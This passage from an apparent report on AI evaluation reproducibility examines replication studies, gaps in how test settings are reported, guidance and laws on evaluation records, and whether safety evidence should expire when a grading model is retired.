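The third case is a real study that its author can no longer repeat. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open-weight models to extract the structure of a prompt several times and measured how often the answers matched. All eight ran on one company's servers, and within ten weeks the company had withdrawn four of the models. Others could run the weights elsewhere, but on a different serving stack.

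Sarkar had stored 293 raw outputs. After half of the study's eight models had become unavailable, Sarkar used the existing data to check seven of the study's claims and assumptions, and corrected its conclusions. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. That model stayed last in 99% of random resamplings of the prompts, while the top-ranked model stayed first in only 68%. A different but equally reasonable rule for combining repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models.

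Sarkar first described a DeepSeek model as inaccessible, then realised that the study's own time limit on requests was the most likely cause. The company had retired the model by then, so nobody could test this. Sarkar had also started saving raw outputs only partway through the study, so the record for one of the eight models contains scores without outputs. The study therefore mixes re-scorable and re-analysable evidence.

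### How often published work can be repeated

The best count comes from software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading 2024 conferences. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's services, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team tried to run all 18 without asking the original researchers for help, and succeeded with five.

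They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost neared $500, and calculated the range that contained 95% of the new results. An original figure counted as reproducible if it fell inside that range. No study had all of its figures reproduced. Most figures were reproducible in two of the studies, but not in the other three.

The gaps were sometimes large. One article had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, while the repeat runs gave between 46% and 55%. The article did not specify its GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that choice. Even in one of the two mostly successful repetitions, the share of flagged code that was actually vulnerable ranged from 50% to 82% between runs of the same test.

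These problems affected the 18 articles, some of which had more than one:

| Problem | Articles |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Conflicting or unspecified software versions | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| A discontinued outside service | 1 |

Retirement was the only cause of failure specific to commercial models, and it was permanent. Most of the work in one article used code-davinci-002, the Codex model that OpenAI withdrew, so that part could not be repeated. But most of the failures were due to poor records, which vendors do not control. Of all 85 articles, 35 shared no code or data, and eight did not name the model. Badges for reusable materials were little help, because half of the articles that had earned one no longer met its requirements a year after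 publication.

The study covers one field and one vendor, and it included articles from the second conference only if they had a badge. Its percentages may not apply to safety evaluations, and there seems to be no equivalent count of attempts to repeat them.

The closest available figures are about how fully test settings are reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,461 public results, each one model's score on one measure in one benchmark. For 96.5% of them, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to run the test again, such as temperature or maximum reply length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outside evaluator, developers supplied none of these settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6%.

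Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, with only 0.8% of their results coming solely from the model's developer, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. Independent figures are valuable because different parties often disagree. Among 181 groups of results reported by several organisations, 52% differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set.

The 96.5% figure probably understates how hard it is to repeat a graded safety test, because a result can include all the basic settings without identifying the model that graded it. Reuel and colleagues also provide a field for recording that a model or benchmark is out of date, but at the time of their count, nobody had filled it in for any result.

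### What guides and laws require

Several guides describe the records an auditor would want. The most detailed list is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs from both the target model and the grader, record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, and use the same graders whenever they compare results. With these records, auditors could re-score most evidence. However, the guide excludes red-team testing, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, so it does not formally cover many safety evaluations.

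Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing the grader's prompt and version, how thoroughly people checked its grades, and any conflict of interest. If some material is too dangerous to publish, it suggests sharing it with trusted bodies such as governments. A regulator may therefore be able to fully re-score a result that the public sees only as a percentage, and should ask for the transcripts before dismissing it.

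Chehbouni and colleagues come closest to addressing retired graders. In their checklist, they ask for the grader's exact version, settings and date of access, along with an open alternative and a retirement plan. Following the checklist would prepare an evaluator well, but it has no rule for judging results that a retired grader has already produced.

AI 800-2 is guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international guide still cited the draft in July. AI 800-2 is voluntary, so a safety case can depart from it without breaking any rule.

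The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a firmer standard. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it appears to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). This brief statement of the requirement doesn't specify whether a result must be reproducible only when the developer reports it or for as long as the developer relies on it, and a retired grader matters far more in the second case.

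New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once required more of large developers. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required them to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The version signed that December also made them keep documents about their safety protocol for five years and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

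On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a considerably amended version of the law that closely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures but omits the outside audit. The wording on replicable tests was probably removed too, since it had no counterpart in California's approach. Anyone who wants to rely on that wording should check the amended statute, which the state will enforce from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

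Neither state's law seems to address what happens to a test result when the model that graded it is retired. Both focus mainly on what developers disclose, and a developer could publish an accurate summary of a test without keeping any transcripts. A regulator who wants evidence that can be re-scored will therefore have to ask for it, ideally before the developer runs the test.

### Whether old evidence should expire

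Some readers would go further and stop accepting evidence once nobody can re-run it. They argue that a mistake in a test nobody can repeat may never be found, and that a developer who benefits from the mistake has little reason to look for it. Angermeir and colleagues worry that studies nobody can reproduce will become "time-bound artefacts" that record what a technology could do at one moment. They argue that if findings fail after a year, the field should question whether such research is sustainable.

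Attacks also improve. Gray Swan's stronger attacker model succeeded against Claude Opus 5 much more often than the older attack had. The earlier success rate is still an accurate record of the older attack, but a safety case that relied on it today would badly understate the risk. An expiry date would force the developer to test again.

One argument for keeping old results is that a measurement describes the system at the time of the test, and retiring the grader does not change what happened then. A hospital does not discard last year's blood test results when it replaces the machine that ran them. Angermeir and colleagues accept that a study that can't be repeated can still have some value if it is described well enough, although they found that few were. Without old results, a regulator also could not tell whether a developer's systems had become safer over five years.

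If evidence expired when the model behind it was retired, vendors would also have too much power. A vendor could invalidate a competitor's safety case by withdrawing one model, even if the competitor's system had not changed and people had checked every verdict.

There is a better case for letting evidence expire when it supports a claim about the present than when it supports a claim about the past. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) distinguishes assessing a system at one point in time from evaluating it continuously, and recommends that organisations decide when and how often to test again. A safety case usually needs both kinds of evidence. The claim "The March version produced harm in about 6% of these conversations" can remain sound indefinitely if the transcripts exist. The claim "The assistant is safe enough to stay in use" needs a review date, and an earlier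 review whenever the developer changes the assistant or a much stronger attack appears.

When a grader is retired, the developer should do a smaller check, classifying the evidence again and confirming that the remaining records still support each claim. Any claim they no longer support should lapse, because reviewers presume a system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. This gives developers a reason to keep transcripts and collect human labels while the grader is still available, and it does not penalise those who already have.
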